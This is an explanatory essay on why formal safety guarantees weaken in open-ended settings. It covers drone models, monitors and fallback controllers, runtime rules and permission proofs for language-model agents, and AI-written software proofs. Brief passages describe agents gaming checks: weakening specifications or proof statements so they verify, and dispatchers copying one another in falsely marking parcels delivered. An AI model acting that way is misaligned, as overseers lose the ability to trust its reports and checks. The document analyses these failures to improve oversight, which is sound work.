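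Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, developed intervals that can recover when new data contradict them. Each interval has a strength, which is the number of past observations it counts as. New data shift both ends of the interval, and the shift is larger if the data contradict it. Capping the strength makes the method gradually forget old data. They tested it on a chain of 30 states in which the agent had to choose the action most likely to move it forward. Partway through, they swapped the probabilities, so the best action became the worst. Among the methods they compared, only theirs found the best policy both before and after the change, and lower caps made it adapt faster. They left the Hoeffding intervals out of this test because guarantees of that kind "lose all meaning" once the probabilities change.

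However, the adaptive intervals have no stated confidence level. If the drone's old interval for crashes has a strength of 500 when new data contradict it, the 1,000 attempts with 30 crashes move it to between 2.3% and 2.4%. This is much closer to the true rate of 3% than the pooled estimate, but the interval is narrow and still doesn't contain the true rate. Engineers who want a guarantee with a stated confidence have to discard the data from before the change and start counting again.

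## Why open-ended settings weaken the guarantees

When a new building made the air at the dock more turbulent, the probabilities in the drone's model became wrong, but the list of outcomes stayed right. An attempt could still end only in docking, a push-back or a crash. The engineers could therefore repair the model by counting the outcomes again, but counting doesn't help when something happens that isn't on the list.

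Suppose a child flies a kite near the dock. The line is too thin for the drone's camera to pick out, and it catches in a rotor. The drone hangs a metre from the dock with its motors running. The model's only states are docked, crashed, at the midpoint and at the depot, and none of them describes this situation.

### What makes a setting open-ended

A setting is *open-ended* if nobody can list its possible situations, actions or goals in advance. A setting can be large, random or partly hidden without being open-ended. Go has about $2 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions, but its rules generate every one of them. A die roll is random, but its six possible outcomes are known. A drone's wind sensor may be too unreliable to show whether the air is calm or gusty, but the drone's POMDP includes both. Planning in a POMDP may be undecidable over an infinite horizon, but the model still includes everything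 that can happen in it.

A list of possible observations always exists in a trivial sense. A tiny camera with 3,072 colour values, each from 0 to 255, can produce only $256^{3072}$ images, and some of them show kite lines. But the engineers have no prediction of what follows such an image. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness in terms of prediction, which avoids the difficulty that such a list always exists.

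Their definition concerns a system that produces a sequence of *artifacts* and an *observer* who tries to predict them. The artifacts might be inventions or game strategies or, for the drone, the situations that its neighbourhood presents from day to day. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for this observer if it is both novel and learnable:

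$$\text{Novelty:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnability:}\quad \forall t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Novelty means that if an observer stops learning at time $t$, there will always be a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that each future artifact becomes easier to predict as the observer sees more of the past.

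A television that shows random noise is not open-ended. Once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, only aleatoric uncertainty remains, and later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise is novel but not learnable, because the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next. The drone's gusts are like the first television's noise, but its neighbourhood is closer to being open-ended. Kites appear one year, delivery robots the next and a rival company's drones after that, and an observer who has followed the earlier changes will predict the later ones better.

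By this definition, the expected error of any fixed predictor of an open-ended system keeps rising, and this includes a model that engineers freeze in order to prove something about it. The frozen model need not become dangerously wrong, because its expected errors could run 0.09, 0.099, 0.0999 and so on, always rising but never passing 0.1. But the engineers can't find its largest error by waiting, because a larger one always comes later.

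The answer also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that learned from a space of 25 billion simulated tasks, kept acquiring new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it *finitely* open-ended, with a horizon of one month. A drone that works in a fenced yard for a week may meet nothing new, even if it would meet plenty over ten years in a town.

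The agent can itself produce novelty. Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, and they acknowledge that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design". Learnability lets people understand such a system's discoveries afterwards, but it does little to help an operator predict what the system will do.

### How a guarantee lapses without an error in its proof

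The argument against relying on guarantees in open-ended settings has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every guarantee about an agent's effects is relative to a model and a specification.
2. In an open-ended setting, nobody can complete the model or the specification in advance.
3. A guarantee can therefore lapse although every step of its proof is correct.

The kite line causes a different failure in each discipline. A policy learned by RL outputs an action for every image, even one unlike any in its training. For an image of a tangled rotor, the output depends on weights that training adjusted for other situations. The convergence theorem for Q-learning gives no guarantee for an agent that has never been tangled. The agent could keep learning, but only by trial and error while caught in a child's kite line.

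The planner's failure is easier to trace. After an attempt, the drone's sensors report neither a docking nor a crash, so the midpoint is the only state left in the model. The belief update gives it a probability of 1, and the planner orders another attempt, which makes the drone pull harder on the line. A faster computer would give the same order, because the model has no state for being tangled and no action for stopping the motors.

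A model checker has computed that 1.1% of flights crash, and a second program has confirmed the certificate. Both results are still correct for the model. But if the drone drags the line through the child's hand, it breaks none of its requirements, which cover only crashes and docking. Adding a "tangled" state to the model wouldn't change that unless someone also decided that a drone must not pull on a line a person is holding, and added that as a requirement.

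Some guarantees need no model of the world, which one might raise as an objection to the first premise. The proof that a small network never chooses the narrow route in winds between 4 and 8 m/s holds whatever happens in the neighbourhood. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) rank specifications that hold in every possible world highest on their safety scale. Such proofs are valuable, but they concern the agent's outputs, and connecting an output to what happens to a child requires a model. They also assume that the computer runs the network as written. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

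### Modelling only what safety depends on

The second premise faces stronger objections. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods called *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three components. A world model describes how the agent's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. They argue that the world model can be incomplete as long as it covers the effects that matter to the specification, if possible by *over-approximation*, which means allowing for more than can really happen.

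The engineers could require, for example, that the drone enter only space that its sensors have confirmed to be empty. The model then needs no separate states for kites, cranes and balloons, because anything solid counts as an obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people similarly. The model could allow a pedestrian to make any movement at up to 3 m/s, rather than predict what the pedestrian will do, and the verifier would check all of these movements. A proof from such a model remains valid when pedestrians change their habits, as long as none of them moves faster than 3 m/s.

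This works well for requirements about the agent's own position, speed or energy, but it makes the agent cautious. Within five seconds, a pedestrian who can move at 3 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in an area of about 700 square metres, and a drone that has to stay clear of the whole area may have nowhere to land. Allowing for every possible movement leads back to the game that the drone can win only by staying on the ground.

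Deciding what matters to safety also takes foresight. "Confirmed to be empty" assumes that the sensors detect whatever is there, which is false for the kite line. The problem is worse when the requirement is broad, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world, so the engineers can't safely leave much out of the model, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

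### One proof for a whole family of environments

Engineers can also leave parts of the model open, within stated bounds. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Ain, Kole and colleagues, 2026) does this for a single drone that follows a fixed mission policy. The model describes the drone's motion in three dimensions, its battery, obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits, but treats the layout of the environment as unknown. An *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, then looks for a layout and a flight that together violate the mission's requirements. The solver may find such a counterexample or prove that none exists, in which case the policy meets its requirements in every environment within the bounds.

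Testing can't match this coverage. Three obstacles in a space of 20 by 20 by 10 cells can be arranged in about 10.7 billion ways, so a million simulated layouts would cover roughly one in 10,000 of them.

The bounds are still a list that someone wrote in advance. They exclude a fourth obstacle and, if the model's obstacles are fixed blocks, a kite line that sags and drifts. Widening the bounds makes the search harder and helps only with kinds of variation that the engineers have thought of. Ain and colleagues address open-endedness by stating precisely where the guarantee ends. Somebody can check the condition "at most three obstacles, none of them moving" before take-off, or the drone can monitor it in flight.

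### Noticing the unfamiliar and falling back

The drone doesn't need to identify what it has encountered if it can tell that it has left the conditions covered by its proof. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car with monitors that check whether the assumptions of its world model still hold. If those assumptions fail, a backup system with a shorter specification and a model with weaker assumptions takes over. The backup might be guaranteed only to stop the car without hitting anything, for instance, and no longer to reach the destination. Switching the car off would not be enough, because a moving car without a controller is dangerous.

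Using a monitor to trigger a backup such as landing is probably the best practical answer to the argument, since landing can work for kites, balloons and things nobody has invented yet. But the original guarantee then becomes conditional, because the drone stays safe only if the monitor raises the alarm in time and the backup's own assumptions hold. Either condition can fail. A drone that flies at 6 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 9 metres to stop, so detecting a kite line at 5 metres is too late. A monitor that checks for changed dynamics would detect nothing until the line touched the rotor. The backup can also fail, since landing is safe only if the ground below is clear, and hovering is safe only until the battery runs out.

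False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. Suppose new kinds of hazard occur on one flight in a thousand, and the monitor catches all of them but also raises the alarm on 1% of ordinary flights. At a hundred flights a day, it would cause about one needless emergency landing a day, and about ten out of eleven alarms would be false. An operator will be tempted to reduce its sensitivity.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest authorising the agent only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or stop. This helps because, as in the simulation lemma, the effect of model errors accumulates with each step. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon$ at one in 10,000, a drone that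 provably stays out of a no-fly zone for forty steps in the model will do so in reality with a probability of at least 99.6%. Over a year of wide flights, at a hundred a day, there are about 77,000 steps, and the guaranteed probability drops to 0.05%.

However, someone has to supply $\epsilon$, and it has to include the chance of meeting something nobody has thought of. The Good-Turing method estimates this chance using the share of observations whose kind has appeared only once so far. If three of the obstacles in a thousand flights were the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next flight meets a new kind is about 0.3%. But the method assumes that future flights resemble past ones, and in an open-ended setting new kinds may start to appear faster.

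### Models that keep growing

A drone that can only fall back will make an emergency landing whenever it encounters a kite. To deliver parcels on windy afternoons, it needs a model that includes kites. Delgrange observes that current ways of verifying agents during learning need an accurate safety model, fully known dynamics or a small domain, and that open-ended settings offer none of these. Delgrange therefore proposes *foundation world models*, which are persistent, reusable models that agents extend as they meet new situations. The agenda combines rewards derived from formal specifications, verification throughout learning, a running measure of how reliable each part of the model is, and the generation of new models and specifications on the spot.

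Delgrange's warehouse robot must deliver packages without colliding with workers or other robots. If traffic patterns shift and the safety margin shrinks, the verifier rejects risky changes to the policy and sends the robot to collect data where the model is weak. A shortcut with unseen forklifts is labelled "uncertified".

A blocked corridor requires more, because part of the original task has become impossible. A language model proposes a revised specification and writes a small program, in a language such as PRISM's, that describes how the warehouse now seems to work. A model checker tests the program against the specification, and the language model uses any counterexamples to revise its proposal. The robot then carries out part of the task, gathers new observations and repeats the cycle.

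Dalrymple and colleagues also expect language models to write world models as programs that experts can inspect. They suggest keeping a probability distribution over many candidate models instead of relying on one, because learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. Calculating this distribution exactly is usually intractable, but approximations may be good enough.

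Delgrange proposes an agenda rather than a working system, and acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent, repeated verification may be slow, and errors may grow as models and specifications drift. Fast verification would not help if the language model left out the forklifts, because the program could still pass every check.

An agent that can revise its specification might also weaken a safety requirement. AutoSpec's repairs never weaken the user's requirement, but a revision after a blocked corridor has to relax something. The proposal contains no proof that the agent will relax the deadline rather than the safe distance from workers. The engineers could forbid changes to the safety requirements, but then any gaps in those requirements would remain.

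Still, extending the model is the only one of these responses that uses learnability. Each new hazard the agent understands makes later ones easier to predict. When the agent meets a new hazard, it has no guarantee about that hazard and depends on the backup until it has modelled it.

### The case against guaranteed safe AI

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. One example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have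 lowered the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. To predict precisely what a new virus does to a human body, researchers would have to simulate both over a period of years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body as a starting point. Even if someone proved that a DNA synthesiser was safe, a buyer couldn't easily confirm that their machine was the one described in the proof.

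A reader replied that Dickson had attacked a straw man, since Dalrymple and colleagues mention narrower goals, such as synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. The reader is partly right, because checking orders against a list of known pathogens requires no simulated bodies. But Dickson's objection applies in full to another of their examples, an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a bound. Dickson also overstates the proposal by saying it aims for failure rates of zero, when its definition explicitly allows bounds on probabilities. The two sides are closer than they sound, since Dickson accepts that guarantees about approximate models over short periods are possible, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend short periods.

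A second critic, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list the threats and examine them directly, and adds that even a small modern AI model has billions of parameters, far more than verifiers can handle. Guaranteed safe AI can avoid this size problem by having the verifier check each plan the AI proposes instead of the network that produced it, much as a shield does.

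Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the gap between model and reality by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply when the assumptions are specific enough to monitor, such as a maximum number of obstacles. It is weaker for an assumption like "the model includes everything relevant to harm", which nobody can monitor.

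They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't follow, because a model can be good enough to reach a goal but far too poor to rule out side effects. Similarly, an intruder needs only one way into a building, while whoever certifies the building as secure has to know about all of them.

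A participant in the discussion below Dickson's article gives a sharper version of this problem, in which a program must not trigger an unknown bug in an old MySQL database server somewhere on the internet, even through a series of requests that all look harmless. Programmers can prove that their software does what they want, but to prove that it harms nothing else, they would need a description of every system it might reach. This case involves only software, whose behaviour is exact and repeatable, so the difficulty doesn't come from the messiness of biology.

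### Limits of principle and limits of cost

Steve Omohundro, whose proposals Dickson criticises, answered in the same discussion that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience. If so, some possible model would have covered the kite line, even though the one the engineers could feasibly build did not. Others doubted that anyone can derive everyday models from those laws. In their view, engineers use different approximations for each problem and choose them using measurements. The disagreement matters less for specifications, because the laws of physics do not define harm.

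The table separates difficulties that more computing power would remove from those that it would not.

| Difficulty | Would unlimited computing power remove it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Too many states, or too many cases in a neural network | Yes | Abstraction, better algorithms |
| Deriving a model of kites from known physics | Disputed | Measurements, over-approximation |
| Not knowing the present state of the surroundings | No | Better sensors |
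| Ruling out arbitrarily rare events from finite data | No | A known lower bound on probabilities, a short horizon |
| Deciding whether a POMDP has a good enough policy over an infinite horizon | No | A finite horizon |
| A requirement that nobody has thought of | No | People who revise the specification |

AI has already made proofs easier to produce. In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and by late 2026 AI had well surpassed that level. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but argued that modelling and specification were the harder part. Progress in mathematics is weak evidence against his argument, because a mathematical problem comes with its specification already written.

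Engineers can avoid some theoretical limits by changing the problem. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt, but Omohundro points out that engineers only have to verify the programs they design to be verifiable. An operator can similarly restrict the surroundings by fencing the dock and banning kites within fifty metres. This makes the setting less open-ended and the guarantee stronger, but it also makes an autonomous drone less attractive and isn't possible over a public street.

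### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop tools for this kind of guarantee. According to its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the programme originally aimed to demonstrate useful AI under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

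Both aims have changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the programme dropped its plan to develop specialised AI because Dalrymple, then its director, expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary abilities soon. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding round for AI that controls physical systems, but existing projects will run to completion. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and a call for teams to build and verify critical software, or to attack it, closed on 1 July. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

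ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. But the premises about incomplete models and specifications also apply less to cybersecurity. A programming language has exact rules, and people can state fairly precisely which connections a firewall must refuse. The American programme HACMS had already produced formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks by experts, including on a crewed helicopter.

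Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. The plan for later work on physical systems still includes a main controller, a monitor that compares observations with the model, and a backup controller. The goal is to certify the three together.

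## Agents built on language models

Suppose the drone's operator puts a language-model agent in charge of dispatch. The agent reads customers' messages and weather reports, chooses a route for each parcel, and acts by calling tools, which are programs that send a drone, issue a refund or answer a customer. The setting is open-ended because nobody can list everything customers might write. But the tools are software that accepts only certain calls, so they are much easier to model than a street where people fly kites.

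### Text as state, tool calls as actions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines such an agent much like a POMDP. The agent has states, actions and observations, a function that turns each observation into a state, and a policy that maps the user's instruction and the state to an action. For the dispatcher, an action is a tool call with its arguments, and an observation is the text the tool returns. The natural choice of state is the *context*, the text the language model can take into account at once.

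With this choice the agent's policy is memoryless, because the language model picks its next words using only the context. Repeated runs still differ, as the consistency measurements showed. The drawback is the number of states, since a context of 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold $10^{500{,}000}$ different texts. Two customers who place the same order in different words put the dispatcher in different states, so counting transitions works no better than it does for camera images.

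The *harness*, the software that runs the language model and its tools, also affects the state. When the context is full, the harness replaces older text with a summary. In *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF*, Wang and Akella (2026) limited Claude Opus 5.5 to a context of 100,000 tokens and had it build a social-media server. Whether it finished depended on when the summaries were due, although they ran each setup only once.

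| Part of the process | How well engineers can model it |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Exactly, as a logical formula |
| Tools | Exactly, if their code is available |
| The language model's choices | Statistically, after merging many texts into a few states |
| Messages, web pages and the physical world | Poorly, except by allowing for anything |

Proving properties of the language model itself is not yet feasible, since formal verification is difficult even for transformers with 70,000 weights. The methods that follow do not require such a proof.

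### Rules before each call

The simplest method checks every tool call before it takes effect. A rule in AgentSpec has a trigger, a list of yes-or-no conditions, and a response that follows if all the conditions hold. In one example, a rule triggered by "transfer" requires the user to confirm if the recipient is outside the family. The agent can send 100 dollars to the user's son Bob at once, but it must wait for confirmation before sending money to a new colleague with the same name. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a prepared action, or prompt the language model to reconsider.

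Unlike a shield, such a rule doesn't need a model of what happens next. Wang and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated household robot that received ten kinds of hazardous instructions. Without the rules, the robot carried out 79% of the instructions that involved breaking or dropping things and 29% of those that created a fire hazard. With the rules, it carried out none of the hazardous instructions, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

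The zeros are less impressive than they look, because the rules were written from descriptions of the same risks. But some rules should also cover new hazards. One allows the robot to pour water only onto objects listed as safe to wet, such as houseplants. This protects laptops, as well as devices that haven't been invented yet. However, the robot will also refuse to water a new kind of plant until somebody adds it to the list.

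In another test, a programming agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report over 90%, apparently because they leave out 58 programs that turned out not to contain the flaw in question. The rules also flagged 58 programs that proved harmless on inspection. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household robot, 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards.

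### Forecasting a violation

A rule that checks only an agent's next call can act too late to prevent a violation. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system first released as Pro2Guard, gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The agent starts to boil water, then goes to fetch a parcel from the porch. Neither action breaks the rule, but together they may lead to a violation ten minutes later.

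ProbGuard uses a small Markov chain to forecast an agent's safety violations. It describes each situation by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Three questions give at most eight states. ProbGuard's developers record runs of the agent, count the transitions between states, and use PRISM to compute the probability that the agent will stay safe from each state onwards. If this probability falls below a threshold $\theta$, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The warning includes the rule at risk, the current state and the transition that makes a violation likely.

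They tested it on household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.3$ | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.7$ | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest monitor prevented most unsafe runs, but only by stopping nearly every run. It lowered the share of unsafe runs by 38 percentage points and the share of completed tasks by 49 points. Warnings prevented fewer violations but preserved four fifths of the completed tasks.

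Part of this caution may come from the way ProbGuard fills gaps in its data. For household tasks it adds 1 to the count of every transition that experts consider possible, so the estimated probability is

$$\hat P(s' \mid s) = \frac{n(s,s') + 1}{n(s) + k(s)}$$

where $n(s,s')$ counts the moves from $s$ to $s'$, $n(s)$ counts all moves from $s$, and $k(s)$ is the number of possible next states. Suppose the records contain 30 moves from a state with three possible successors, and none of the moves led to the unsafe one. The formula still gives that move a probability of 1/33, or 3%. An agent that will pass through the state ten times therefore has an estimated risk of 26%, enough for a stop at $\theta = 0.9$, although nobody has seen it fail.

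The monitor also raised false alarms when its developers applied it to Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. At $\theta = 0.7$ it warned of violations up to 39 seconds ahead, but it also raised the alarm on every safe drive. At $\theta = 0.3$ it raised no false alarms and warned of violations between 0.01 and 16 seconds ahead.

The forecasts come without a guarantee. The developers learned each chain from only 30 runs. They calculated that household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs for 95% confidence that a forecast is within ten percentage points of the truth. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if the few questions capture everything relevant. A dispatcher that read an hour ago that a parcel contains urgent medicine may take more risks, but the chain would treat it like any other dispatcher. The chain also describes an agent that has never received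 a warning, so its forecasts may be wrong for one that has.

### Plans and models that a checker can reject

A language model can also propose a complete plan for another program to test before anyone acts on it. Suppose the dispatcher plans three deliveries, and a checker simulates the plan on a model of the drone. The checker finds that the battery will be too low for the third delivery and returns the failed step with the reason. The language model adds a charging stop, and the checker tests the new plan. An unreliable language model makes the search longer, but any plan that passes is still valid in the model of the drone. If one proposal in five is right and the attempts are independent, the search takes five attempts on average. ProbGuard's warnings give the agent similar feedback, but the agent may ignore them, which is one reason 14% of the runs were still unsafe.

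If nobody has a model of the task, the language model may have to write that too, as in Delgrange's proposal for the warehouse robot. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains why this is much riskier, using results from a benchmark called SysMoBench. The benchmark's developers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, using TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the paper that introduced the underlying algorithm. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across frontier language models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code.

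Counterexamples can't correct this kind of error, just as they can't correct the omission of forklifts from the warehouse model. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the model and the program on the same inputs and comparing the results, which catches some of the differences. An inaccurate model can still help people find bugs, since they can confirm each one in the code. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 translate another of the company's products into formal language and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts.

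Delgrange also suggests using the checker's verdicts as a reward for training the language model. This might lead it to write better formal models, but it might also teach it to leave out whatever could go wrong, because such models are the easiest to verify. Tolmach and Klaus see the same incentive in an agent rewarded for completing proofs, since weakening the statement is easier than finding the bug.

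### Permissions as logic

Permissions suit formal proof better than plans do, because the written policy determines what the agent may do. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a restricted environment for running agents, checks the program, destination, method and path of every action. An agent that hits a limit can propose a change to its policy, and a person decides whether to approve it. An agent that works for days may propose many changes, and their combined effects can be hard to see. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) therefore uses Z3, an SMT solver, to analyse the changes. Amazon had already applied such methods to permissions in its cloud.

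The basic question is whether the proposed policy allows anything that the old one forbade. In logical terms, the solver looks for a request $r$ that satisfies

$$\text{new}(r) \land \neg\,\text{old}(r)$$

Suppose the dispatcher may only read orders. Its policy allows the method GET, which fetches data, on any path that begins with "/orders/". The dispatcher proposes a policy that allows GET and POST, which can change data, on paths that begin with "/orders/today/". A hurried reviewer might take this for a tightening, because it covers fewer paths. With $m$ for the method and $p$ for the path, the query becomes

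$$(m = \text{GET} \lor m = \text{POST}) \land p \in T \land \neg\,(m = \text{GET} \land p \in O)$$

where $O$ contains the paths that begin with "/orders/" and $T$ those that begin with "/orders/today/". Every path in $T$ is also in $O$, so the last part can be true only if the method isn't GET. That leaves POST, and the solver returns an example, such as a POST request to "/orders/today/17". The reviewer now knows that the change would let the dispatcher alter today's orders.

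If the dispatcher removes POST from its proposal, no request satisfies the formula. The solver's answer then proves that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't, which testing couldn't establish because there are infinitely many possible paths. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) makes the same point about policies that AI agents write, which may pass the existing tests but fail on other inputs. Google has released a tool that uses Z3 to prove properties of such policies.

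Some policy languages are so expressive that no algorithm can compare every pair of policies. According to *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026), OpenShell is adopting the Cedar language partly because it avoids this problem. Cedar is also meant to prepare for *temporal* policies, which cover sequences of actions. The dispatcher might have permission to read customers' addresses and to post on a public status page, but should not post there after reading an address. The requirement is $\mathsf{G}(\text{read address} \to \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{post publicly})$, and a query about single requests can't express it.

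Wang and Akella apply a similar check to the harness. In their system, the agent writes its own rules, such as when to summarise its context, and a verifier must prove that each rule meets specified requirements before it loads. Linux already takes a similar approach with eBPF, which lets users add small programs to the core of the operating system once a verifier accepts them.

A permission proof only compares the new policy with the old one. If the old policy already allowed refunds of any size, the query would not flag a new policy that does too. The proof also covers requests but not their effects, so its usefulness is limited by how well the engineers know what each tool does with a request.

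### Proofs about 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Claude produced proofs about existing software on a scale that had been far too expensive with human experts. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the work, which Anthropic did with the company Theorem. The two companies started from *fuzz tests*, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes, and turned 239 of them, from 123 open-source libraries, into theorems about the compiled programs.

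Each theorem shows that a program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Inputs of this size can have about 500 million bits, so testing can try only a negligible share of them. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

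EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of these guarantees. The guarantees cover single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. They apply only to the chosen entry points and don't rule out other bugs. Claude couldn't prove some programs safe, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those programs.

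The restriction to RISC-V, a relatively uncommon type of processor, may not last. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux process on x86, which is harder to model but far more widely used. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) went beyond proofs about crashes, reporting that AI agents had proved several security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proofs apply to unmodified machine code for ARM processors, the kind in most phones.

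### When proofs become cheap

The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, which nobody has to read because the kernel of the proof checker Lean has confirmed every step. But the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the required properties, and people do have to check those, because a mistake there could make a valid proof's conclusion worthless. AI has made finding proofs much easier, so more of the remaining work and risk lies in deciding what to prove.

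Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, give an example of how a specification can go wrong unnoticed. Researchers gave a language model the deliberately false step that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct value is 45). When the model translated the step into Lean, it declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the condition can never hold, and Lean accepts the false claim as a theorem. In another test, an agent produced formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. Lean could process 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the original. In a test with specifications for programs, language models that served as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

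Anthropic largely avoided this difficulty by using existing fuzz tests, which check that a library doesn't crash. That requirement is the same for every library, but it is weak, because a library that always returned the wrong answer would meet it. Claude proved something stronger about the Linux kernel's compression code, that it follows the published standard for the zlib format. Most software has no such standard, and there is certainly none for a dispatcher that should choose sensible routes and treat customers fairly.

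### Correct tools in the hands of an agent

Suppose Claude proves that the dispatcher's flight tool never crashes and always sends the drone on the requested route. The proof covers every possible request, so the tool will correctly carry out even a foolish one, such as a narrow flight in a storm. A proof about a program shows that it responds properly to each input, but a bound on an agent must also account for which inputs the agent chooses, how often, and what happens in the world afterwards.

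Verified tools can still make such a bound possible. If the flight tool provably refuses the narrow route, a model checker can treat the language model as an arbitrary policy and compute the highest crash probability that any policy could cause. This is 1.1% per flight, whatever the dispatcher has read or misunderstood, compared with 5% if the tool allows both routes. The calculation requires no knowledge of the language model, but it does depend on gust probabilities, which no proof about software can supply. Because the bound applies only per flight, the tool also needs a daily limit. A dispatcher that ordered 1,000 unnecessary flights on the wide route would cause about eleven crashes.

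### Agents that copy each other's cheating

A company with many drones might use a team of language-model dispatchers that read each other's messages. If one of them cheats, for example by marking undelivered parcels as delivered, and gets away with it, the others may do the same.

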